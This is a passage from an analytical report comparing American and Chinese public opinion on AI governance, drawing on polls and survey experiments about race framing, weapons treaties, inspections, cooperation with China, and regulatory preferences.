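| Foreign government | −31% | +27% | +12% (n.s.) |
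| No oversight necessary | −27% | +31% | 0% (n.s.) |

People who value American leadership are more likely to choose each of the options, even a foreign government, so valuing it mostly distinguishes people who have a view from people who don't. The increase is smallest for a multinational partnership, so among people who named an option, the strongest supporters of American leadership seem to have been slightly less likely than others to choose a partnership.

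Concern about China has a clearer effect. If two people are otherwise alike, one who answers 10 on both American leadership and concern about China has about 3.5 times the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership as one who answers 5 on both. Monitoring has a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Moving from 5 to 10 on that scale multiplies the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over the US government by about 1.6. These figures come from subtracting the coefficients for one option from those for the other. They are rough estimates because the published table has no standard errors from which to calculate their margins of error.

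The paper also suggests that, even among people who see AI as a national contest, those who care more about monitoring are more supportive of multinational governance. The published model can't establish this, because it estimates one average effect of monitoring for everybody. Testing the claim would require an interaction term, which allows the effect to differ between people who worry about China and people who don't. The regression better supports the paper's more cautious suggestion that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by non-American institutions.

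Young Americans are friendlier to China than older Americans are, but in this survey they weren't the main supporters of multinational institutions. Members of Generation X and older Americans had about 1.7 times Gen Z's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". People in households earning at least $50,000 had more than twice the odds of those in households earning under $25,000.

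### A weapons treaty, with the objections included

A University of Maryland study presented respondents with arguments closer to those a real treaty would face. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, the university's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, with a reported margin of error of ±3 points. Respondents read a briefing and judged arguments for and against a proposal before giving their own view. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material for accuracy and balance.

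One proposal was for the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. An international agency would enforce the ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 74% and 81% of respondents found the supporting arguments convincing, including that the weapons could get out of control. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including that enemies using such weapons could gain the upper hand if America and its allies held back, and that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties.

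In the end, 74% favoured the treaty, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. The same survey found slightly more support, 79%, for a purely domestic rule under which the government would test AI programs that make important decisions about people. Support for the treaty was down from 81% in March 2024.

If at least 60% found the argument about enemies convincing and 74% supported the treaty, then at least 34% must have done both. So at least nearly half of the treaty's supporters accepted that it could help an enemy but still wanted it. This is the best evidence that a warning about rivals doesn't automatically turn the public against an AI treaty, at least when people also hear the case for one.

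How far the result applies to China is less certain. The argument mentioned "enemies", and many respondents may have thought first of Russia. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 40% of Americans called Russia an enemy and 21% called China one, though another 33% called China unfriendly. A treaty open to all countries may also sound fairer than a bargain between two powers. When YouGov listed thirteen countries and asked which should be allowed to have nuclear weapons, 44% chose none, while 31% included the United States. Many Americans evidently like rules that apply to every country, including their own.

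Public support is harder to win for limits on general-purpose AI than for a ban on autonomous weapons. The average voter would not notice the effects of a weapons ban, while limits on the most advanced AI systems could delay new medicines or reduce the profits of companies that voters work for or invest in. The weapons treaty also has a simple moral appeal, because it would stop machines from deciding to kill people. The Maryland result therefore applies most directly to the narrow commitment that Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It is weaker evidence that Americans would support common safety tests, and weaker still that they would support a mutual slowdown.

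The survey's format probably also raised support for the treaty. Respondents read a balanced briefing and answered a few minutes later. During a ratification debate, most voters would get their arguments from politicians and advertising, and some would hear only one side.

### Would inspections win over people who distrust Beijing?

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned group, 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. In the Maryland survey, 74% favoured the weapons treaty. If both figures are about right for all adults, at least 48% of Americans would favour the treaty and also distrust China's promises on AI. The surveys used different samples and the treaty question didn't mention China, so this only suggests that many people who distrust China would still support a treaty.

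Inspections are the obvious way to address distrust. The Maryland proposal, which 74% supported, included an agency to enforce the ban, but all respondents evaluated the same package, so the result doesn't show how much the agency added to support. In Fathom's poll, 86% considered trust and verification in AI important even if verification slowed innovation. This shows Americans like the idea of checking AI systems, though the question wasn't about checking another government.

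An agreement with China would require inspections in America as well as in China. Inspectors in Chinese data centres might reassure people who fear Chinese cheating, but the same people might dislike having foreign officials in American data centres. Republicans are the hardest group to satisfy on both counts. They trust China less than Democrats do, and in Fathom's poll they were the only group to prefer full national control to international coordination.

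The choice of inspector may reduce this problem. In the RAND regression, people who thought monitoring more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership to run AI and much less likely to choose a foreign government. They would probably accept inspections by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, more readily than inspections by Chinese officials. This is a guess, though, because RAND didn't ask who should inspect AI.

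To find out whether inspections restore support, a pollster could describe the same agreement with China to four random groups. The first would read about mutual limits with no inspections, the second about inspections by American and Chinese officials, and the third about inspections by an international agency. The fourth would read the third version and also learn that inspectors might miss violations. Comparing the first three groups would show whether inspections increase support and which inspectors increase it more. The fourth group's answers would show whether inspections still increase support after people hear the objection opponents would be most likely to raise.

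Some measures need less trust than others. If China failed to use an incident channel, the United States would be no worse off than it is now, apart from any false sense of security. Distrust should therefore reduce support for a channel less than support for a mutual slowdown, in which a country that cheated could gain a lead. The general question about compliance with limits on AI doesn't test this difference.

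### Building AI together

Pollsters have asked very little about developing AI jointly with China. The most relevant question is from May 2026, when YouGov asked whether "U.S. companies should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". 10% of respondents said they should, 53% said they should not, and 36% weren't sure, with a margin of error of ±4 points.

In the same survey, 39% thought American companies should share medical research and 31% thought they should not. Support for sharing was 29 points higher for medicine than for AI. Americans don't reject all scientific work with China, but most of those with an opinion want to guard AI. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 71% of likely voters said their priority in AI policy was keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose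 giving developers the freedom to innovate. The poll did not offer cooperation with a rival as an option.

YouGov's question is still a poor test of support for pooled development. It describes American companies handing over research, with no mention of China giving anything in return. In a shared project, both countries would contribute staff, chips and money, and both would see the results. Americans might consider that fairer, but it would also give China access to far more than research papers.

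A shared institution is more popular when China isn't mentioned. RAND's "multinational partnership" would manage and operate advanced AI, and was based partly on a proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. It was among the more popular options, though fewer people chose it than "none of the above". Older evidence suggests that Americans would rather have AI built in the US. GovAI (2019), a report from a research centre on AI governance, found that they most trusted the US military and universities to build it. University researchers could plausibly work in a joint laboratory with China, but the military's role is to defend the country against rivals such as China.

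## How much does it matter whether a question speaks of a race or of a shared risk?

Most Americans choose safety rules over speed when a survey question mentions only slower progress, but the choice looks closer when the question mentions losing ground to other countries. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked adults to choose between safety rules and faster development without naming a rival, and 80% chose the rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still favored stricter rules when the polling firm Change Research named China in April 2026. But respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll split over falling behind, as Goddard noted. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives more results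 from that poll.

| Survey | Sample | What respondents considered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure | Support for domestic rules |
| Change Research, April 3–7, 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules | Support for domestic rules |
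| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Whether AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw a real possibility | Perceived danger |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that danger | Split | Support for slowing down alone |

### What each wording adds

Gallup's wording makes the rules easy to choose. The government would only have to "maintain" them, which sounds like keeping existing rules. They would also cover data security, which appeals to people who have never worried about advanced AI. The downside is presented as a delay, and the question doesn't mention another country overtaking the United States. Yet 85% of respondents agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If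 80% wanted the rules and 79% wanted the lead, at least 59% wanted both.

Change Research made it harder to want both by naming China as the country that might take the lead. It also asked about "stricter" rules, which would change present policy. But respondents who think China already leads, or soon will, would see little to lose by accepting rules that might let it lead. In Gallup's survey, more people thought the United States was falling behind in AI (22%) than moving ahead (12%). Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

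Politico's pollsters combined shared-risk framing with race framing. They asked about the destruction of humanity, then about falling behind as a consequence of reducing that danger. They also asked about slowing down, which is a bigger step than keeping or tightening rules. As a result, the split in responses doesn't show how much the mention of falling behind reduced support.

Landymore reports that on another question in the poll, 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough for development to pause. The alternative was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits, and Landymore mentions no rival in describing the question. Support for a pause therefore fell just short of a majority even when the question apparently left out China. Much of the gap between Gallup's 80% and Politico's split may come from the difference between asking about rules for AI and asking about a halt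 to its development.

Supporters of the two parties also disagreed more about a pause than about the danger. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. However, *Poll* (2026) describes an earlier Politico survey in which about three in four Trump voters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for AI, and only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating it.

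### Why comparing polls cannot isolate the wording

The gap between two polls combines several things:

observed gap = effect of wording + difference between samples + change of opinion over time + chance.

Gallup and Politico surveyed adults, while Change Research surveyed registered voters, who tend to be older and more interested in politics. The polls' dates also differ by more than a year. Politico's poll took place in the same month that an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Those events could have raised fear of AI, support for a pause or suspicion of the companies, regardless of the question's wording about China.

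Comparing surveys by the same pollster removes some of these differences. In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules at home that might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority favoured the rules, and a majority still did in April 2026, when the stated downside was China taking the lead, so naming China didn't eliminate majority support. Republican support may have slipped. Swartz describes majorities in every party in 2025, but for 2026 says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Any drop could be due to the mention of China or to another year of Republican leaders arguing that regulation would hand China the lead.

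Some pollsters compare priorities without making respondents choose between them. In March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that more people supported AI safeguards than believed America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for the survey, and its result is consistent with those of the other surveys.

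Assigning respondents to different wordings at random removes every source of the gap except the wording and chance.

### Asking the same people twice

In an older poll with a simpler method, by America's New Majority Project, respondents answered questions about AI policy, considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, then answered again. The group's summary gives no date or sample size, though it refers to a White House document from 2022, so the poll is best treated as a record of past opinion.

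| Preferred policy | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit rapid AI development in the US | 66% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Neither | 15% | 17% |

Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents heard the race argument, but half the sample still wanted limits. Asked to compare the dangers, 43% said Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. At least 10% of respondents therefore thought China was the greater danger but didn't want the fastest development.

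The 14-point rise may overstate or understate the argument's effect. Some people who hear a warning and then get the same question again will guess that the pollster expects a new answer and give one. Others will repeat their first answer to seem consistent. A comparison group that answered twice without thinking about China in between would have shown how much repetition alone changes answers. The poll also did not test a shared-risk message in the same way. It measures how race framing affects support for limits inside the United States.

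### An experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested both kinds of framing with random assignment. YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults for them between June 6 and 14, 2018, with money from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command systems. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other groups read one of these additions:

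- **Nationalism.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that America stays ahead. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- **War risks.** Some prominent thinkers fear that both countries will rush to deploy military AI they don't fully understand or control, causing catastrophic accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
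- **Common humanity.** The same warning about a rush to deploy military AI, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean common safety standards, which are a form of joint safety agreement, or joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, which is closer to pooled development.

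| Group | Respondents | Invest more in military AI: agree | Disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

No message moved agreement with cooperation more than three points from the control group's level. With about 500 people in each group, two groups must differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The messages also didn't push people into having no opinion. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, between 12% and 15% of each group answered "don't know" or skipped a statement.

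The only effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risks message reduced support for military investment. They put the reduction at 27%, which can't mean percentage points, because agreement fell only from 49% to 46%. Most of the change was in how strongly people felt. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. Excluding "don't know" answers, the average rating fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 on the scale from −2 to 2, a relative drop of about 31%, so the 27% probably comes from a similar calculation.

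Even this effect could be due to chance. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If no message had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% test would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The common-humanity message adds to the doubt, because it repeated the war-risks message's warning about accidents word for word and differed only in the quotation. Yet agreement with military investment in that group was about the same as in the control group. Either Musk's line about a world war produced the whole effect, or some of the effect was chance.

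A real difference is more plausible when race framing is compared directly with shared-risk framing. In the two groups that read about accidents, 51% agreed with cooperation, compared with 46% in the nationalism group. That gap of about five points has a margin of error of at least ±5, so the true effect could be from roughly zero to ten points. The gap in average ratings is slightly clearer, at 0.17 points with a margin of about ±0.14 before adjusting for weighting. Shared-risk framing may well have raised support a little, but an effect of 20 or 30 points looks very unlikely.

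The experiment's design probably made the effects smaller. The control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they think of AI without a contest in mind. Both statements then mentioned the arms race and a cost, so all four groups saw some of each frame just before they answered. People's existing beliefs about China also limit how much a single short text can change their answers. A message that politicians repeat for months could have a larger effect, especially if one party adopts it and the other rejects it.

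Respondents' answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.12, among those who read about war risks. Anyone using the danger of an arms race to build support for cooperation can't assume that the public will also turn against military spending.

The statement's mention of giving up American advantages may have affected answers more than the messages did. Elsewhere in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 766 people rated how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage the danger of an escalating AI arms race between the United States and China, and 75% called it very or somewhat important. Only about half of all respondents agreed to cooperation if it meant giving up some American advantages. The questions differ in other ways too, so the mention of lost advantages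 may not explain the whole gap.

Americans' expectations of cooperation with China varied modestly with the kind of danger. In 2018, respondents estimated the chance that the two countries could cooperate on each of three issues, drawn at random from a list of five. The average estimate was highest, at 48%, for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40%, for stopping AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties.

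All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and many respondents in 2018 probably had only a vague idea of what advanced AI was. Opinions may have hardened since, making a short message less effective, or people may now find the warnings more believable. In a newer experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but also built up a private risk, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind could all lead to unsafe choices. But they varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition the same for everyone, so the evidence about falling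 behind comes from how players reacted to each other and from a model of their behaviour. The game also did not directly measure which policies people support. It does suggest that being behind in a race can change people's behaviour, even if reading about one barely changes their survey answers.

### The alternative on offer

A change to the other option in a forced choice can move answers much further than the messages in the 2018 experiment did. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute offered the same bans against different alternatives:

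| Proposed ban | Support when the alternative had no AI rules | Support when the alternative had safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe | 63% | 21% |
| Data centres in the respondent's community | 57% | 38% |

The safeguards for data centres included safety and security standards, transparency rules and job protections such as retraining. When the Institute added them to the question, the share who would allow a data centre rose from 21% to 47%. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* calls this majority support, but 47% is less than a majority. It also says that over 70% of voters in both parties would accept a data centre with safeguards, but those figures must come from a third question, where the only other choice was a data centre without rules. The 19-point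 fall in support for a ban is still well outside the margin of error, which would have been about ±8 points even if the Institute had put each version to only half its sample.

Voters with settled views could still produce such large swings. In the question about more powerful AI, voters preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, safeguards to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. A voter who ranks safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last would choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is safeguards. Changing the sample made little difference. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred safeguards to no regulation by 81% to 6%, and those in toss-up House districts by 81% to 8%.

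The same could happen in a poll about a mutual slowdown. A large majority might choose a slowdown with China if the only alternative were an unregulated race. If the alternative were common safety tests, many of the same people would probably prefer the tests. A government that cited the first result as a mandate for a slowdown would be claiming more support than the poll had shown.

The Institute also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five were forced choices, and three asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal.

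| Oversight option | Alternative | Chose or supported oversight | Chose alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | None offered | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
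| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review process before release | None offered | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal testing for national security risks | None offered | 59% | 23% |

Of the five forced choices, only the one about helping American companies used race framing. The Institute introduced it with an argument that they should "stay ahead of foreign competitors". Safety review still got 69% support, near the top of the range, but the introduction also mentioned officials' fears about national security, which gave respondents a reason for caution as well as speed. The question on federal testing, which got the lowest support, cited critics who warned of government influence over private companies and slower American development. The proposals themselves differ, so the 19-point range doesn't measure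 the effect of framing alone, but a majority supported some kind of oversight across many wordings.

In an earlier survey by the Institute, two questions offered racing other countries as the alternative to caution, but support for the cautious option varied with what it involved. The Institute interviewed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even people who cared mainly about national security had a reason to choose it. Support was much lower when the cautious option was for the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing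 safety restrictions and tests. Half of voters chose this, and 23% chose building as fast as possible to outpace China.

### Rules at home and agreements with China

Nearly all these results are about what the American government should require of American companies, because politicians mostly use the race argument in debates about domestic regulation and pollsters then test whether voters accept it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the race argument as a central one for light regulation in the United States and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The voters' answers show whether they would tolerate rules that China doesn't share.

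Describing AI as a race could reduce support for such rules but increase support for a joint safety agreement, because the agreement would also hold China back. It might not have that second effect if it also made people trust China's promises less. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, the nationalism message may have slightly reduced support for cooperation, but the change could easily have been due to chance.

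The Institute's June 2026 survey allows a rough comparison of support for domestic and international rules within one sample. The question about staying ahead of foreign competitors measures support for domestic review. The question about sharing safety standards with other countries comes closer to measuring support for an international agreement, although the argument for the standards was about allies.

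| Group | Domestic safety review | Shared standards with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 69% | 55% |
| Democrats | 74% | 55% |
| Republicans | 62% | 49% |
| Independents | 70% | 60% |

Support for shared standards was lower in every group, by 19 points among Democrats and 13 points among Republicans, so hostility to foreign entanglements on the right can't be the whole explanation. Part of the drop may come from the format, because the domestic question was a forced choice and the international one asked for support or opposition. The international question also included a warning that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies.

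Gallup's question about cooperation does not include China. When asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% of respondents wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. The majority that Gallup reports for cooperation therefore supports working with allies and friendly countries.

Fear of AI may also raise support for domestic rules more than for international ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of regulatory preferences in several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety to innovation. People who favour solving global problems together, even at some cost to national sovereignty, more strongly preferred international to national regulation. American respondents as a whole showed no clear preference between the two. These are correlations,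 so they don't prove that a frightening message would leave views of international rules unchanged. But they fit the weak results of the 2018 experiment and suggest that an American who becomes more afraid of AI may want stricter rules at home without wanting to negotiate them with Beijing.

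## What does the Chinese public say about the United States, AI and cooperation?

Most Chinese people who answer surveys distrust the United States but want Beijing to cooperate with it when that suits China. They are far more optimistic about AI than Americans and about equally supportive of regulating it. Pollsters have mostly covered these subjects separately, and the question that came closest to asking about a joint safety agreement went only to students at two elite universities. Some respondents may also have withheld opinions that contradict government policy.

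### Cooperation without friendship

NORC surveyed 1,002 adults in mainland China by telephone between April 25 and June 16, 2025, with sponsorship from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, a non-profit organisation that works on US-China relations. Interviewers called mobile numbers at random, so the respondents hadn't volunteered for a panel. The design effect was 1.77, so the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 566, with a margin of error of ±4.1 points.

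In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that 17% of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend to China, while 83% said it was not one. This was the lowest share for any country on the list, although Japan's 18% is effectively the same. By comparison, 83% called Russia a friend. Respondents could only answer yes or no, so someone who saw the United States as a business partner counted the same as someone who saw it as an enemy.

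Interviewers then asked whether China should undertake friendly cooperation with the United States, actively work to limit US power, or do each "when appropriate". The Council asked Americans the equivalent question in its July 2025 survey, and Smeltz and Dong compare the answers in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*.

| Preferred policy towards the other country | Chinese respondents | American respondents |
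|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when appropriate and limit its power when appropriate | 61% | 60% |
| Friendly cooperation | 23% | 18% |
| Actively limit its power | 15% | 18% |

The two publics look almost identical, but the mixed option makes agreement easy, because few people object to doing something "when appropriate" if they can decide when that is. When the Council offered Americans only cooperation or limits in its July 2025 survey, 53% chose cooperation. With the mixed option available, 18% did. The Chinese questionnaire had no two-way version, so nobody knows whether the two publics would still agree without the mixed option. The 61% does show that most Chinese respondents didn't want pure containment.

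Opinion also changed during the survey. On May 12, Beijing and Washington announced a truce in their tariff war. The share calling the United States a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for friendly cooperation without the limits rose from 18% to 28%. If about half the interviews took place before May 12, the margins of error for these changes are roughly ±6 and ±7 points. The rise in support for cooperation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in the share calling the United States a friend is borderline.

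An experiment by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing supports the idea that news affects these attitudes. CISS surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025, using quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. Some respondents first read news about US-China trade. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (CISS, 2025) reports that those who read nothing rated the United States at 41 out of 100. Negative news lowered the rating to 35, while positive news raised it to 48 and neutral news to 50. Neutral news raised the rating as much as positive news did, perhaps because the coverage people usually see is worse than neutral. If China signed an AI agreement and state media covered it favorably, views of the partner would probably improve too.

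Average favourability towards the United States was low in the Tsinghua survey, at 2.38 on a five-point scale, though up from 1.85 a year earlier. 79% of respondents thought Washington was trying to contain China's rise. They saw more room for US-China cooperation on international security and technological innovation than on climate change or public health, which diplomats often treat as easier subjects.

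A newer survey series, China Pulse, found the same preference for cooperating on difficult subjects. The Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 adults from a Chinese company's panel between October 27, 2025, and January 1, 2026. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot in summer 2025. Yet 71% said the two countries had common interests in global security, 68% in technological innovation and only 29% in education. At least 41% of respondents must therefore have considered the United States a threat while also seeing common interests in technological innovation.

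That combination is similar to the views of American voters who dislike Beijing but want to deal with it. But "technological innovation" is vague, and a respondent who wanted access to American chips or joint research projects could have chosen it without wanting any limits on AI.

### An agreement between equals

Chinese respondents are more likely than Americans to want their country to be the dominant world leader. In the 2025 telephone survey, 41% wanted China to be dominant, 48% wanted it to share leadership and 11% wanted it to have no leadership role. When the Chicago Council last asked Americans the equivalent question, in 2023, 22% chose dominance and 66% chose shared leadership.

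The Chicago Council on Global Affairs contrasts the 41% figure for Chinese respondents with the 78% of Americans who think China wants to dominate. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the Americans were judging China's intentions while the Chinese were saying what role China should play. A Chinese respondent could prefer shared leadership and still suspect that their government wants China to dominate.

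Nick Zeller, a China Pulse researcher, told an audience in March 2026 that the Chinese public "understand themselves to be living in a G2 world", one led by two powers, and expect Washington to accept this. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports the remark. The same wave of the survey found that people expect equal treatment in trade with the United States, according to the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*.

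An AI agreement that openly preserved an American lead would be hard to present to people with those expectations. But many Republican voters are uncomfortable with China becoming America's equal. Negotiators could avoid some of this conflict by writing identically worded limits for both countries that don't mention who is ahead.

Growing confidence in China's strength could also make cooperation less attractive to the Chinese public. Among respondents who thought the United States had the stronger economy, 32% favoured friendly cooperation, compared with 23% overall. Among those who thought China's economy was stronger, 25% wanted to limit American power, compared with 15% overall. These are correlations, and they concern the economy. But if beliefs about AI follow the same pattern, a Chinese public convinced that its companies had taken the lead in AI might see less reason to bargain.

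### Trust in AI, and the fears that remain

The Chinese and American publics differ most on trust in AI. In a flash poll by the public relations firm Edelman (2025), 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries from October 17 to 27, 2025. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) also reports that 54% in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States.

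The Chinese figure varies between surveys. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), which came out a few months before the flash poll, reported 72% for China and the same 32% for the United States. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference, since the flash poll's margin was about ±3 points, so either opinion changed or the surveys differed in some other way. The gap between the countries is at least 40 points in both surveys.

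Other surveys also find that Chinese respondents are optimistic about AI. 中华网's *中美受访者对AI的态度为何差异巨大 信任与期待的鸿沟* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that 84% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, compared with 38% of Americans. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but doesn't name the survey. It attributes this optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, begins instead with the different job prospects of young people in the two countries.

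Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to judge imagined uses of AI. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but perceived risk lowered their overall opinion of a use about as much as perceived benefit raised it. Among the Germans, perceived benefit counted about twice as much as perceived risk. The samples were tiny and unrepresentative, so this only hints that optimistic Chinese respondents also weigh AI's dangers.

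The Tsinghua survey is better evidence about the general public. Respondents rated the threat that each of 17 security challenges posed to China, from very low to very high. The table covers some of these challenges and groups the top two ratings together and the bottom two together.

| Challenge | High or very high threat | Low or very low threat |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 60% | 13% |
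| Technological blockade and decoupling | 44% | 24% |
| False information and manipulation online | 42% | 26% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% | 29% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and superintelligence | 30% | 38% |
| Nuclear war | 25% | 45% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of the 17 threats by average score, above nuclear war and terrorism, but three in ten respondents still considered it a serious threat. Respondents worried somewhat more about AI in weapons-related fields than about uncontrolled AI, which suggests that an agreement against particular military or terrorist uses would be easier to explain to the Chinese public than one about superintelligence.

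More Chinese respondents worried about a technological blockade than about either kind of AI danger. If Beijing demanded American chips in return for accepting limits on AI, it would be asking for the concession that American voters most dislike, but many Chinese citizens consider access to technology more urgent than the limits.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries about military AI, including roughly 900 in China. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, the Chinese respondents' average agreement that machines must never decide over life and death without human control was 5.5. But on the same kind of scale, they also gave an average rating of 5.0 to how appropriate it would be to use a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved. Some may have thought the system would only hit equipment, and others may have tended to agree regardless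 of the question. In either case, people who support human control in principle don't necessarily oppose a weapon that works without it.

### Safety, innovation and who should make the rules

The best direct comparison of what Chinese and American people want from AI regulation is a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata interviewed 14,239 adults recruited from online panels in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. The others were in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Dynata used quotas and weights for age, gender and education.

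Respondents compared two proposals for regulating AI, chose one and rated both. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set they read a short text on the benefits and risks. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- **Objective:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation
- **Mode:** government authorities write the rules, or technology firms do
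- **Level:** the regulation works at the national level, or at the international level

The main measure is the marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose:

marginal mean for safety = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown.

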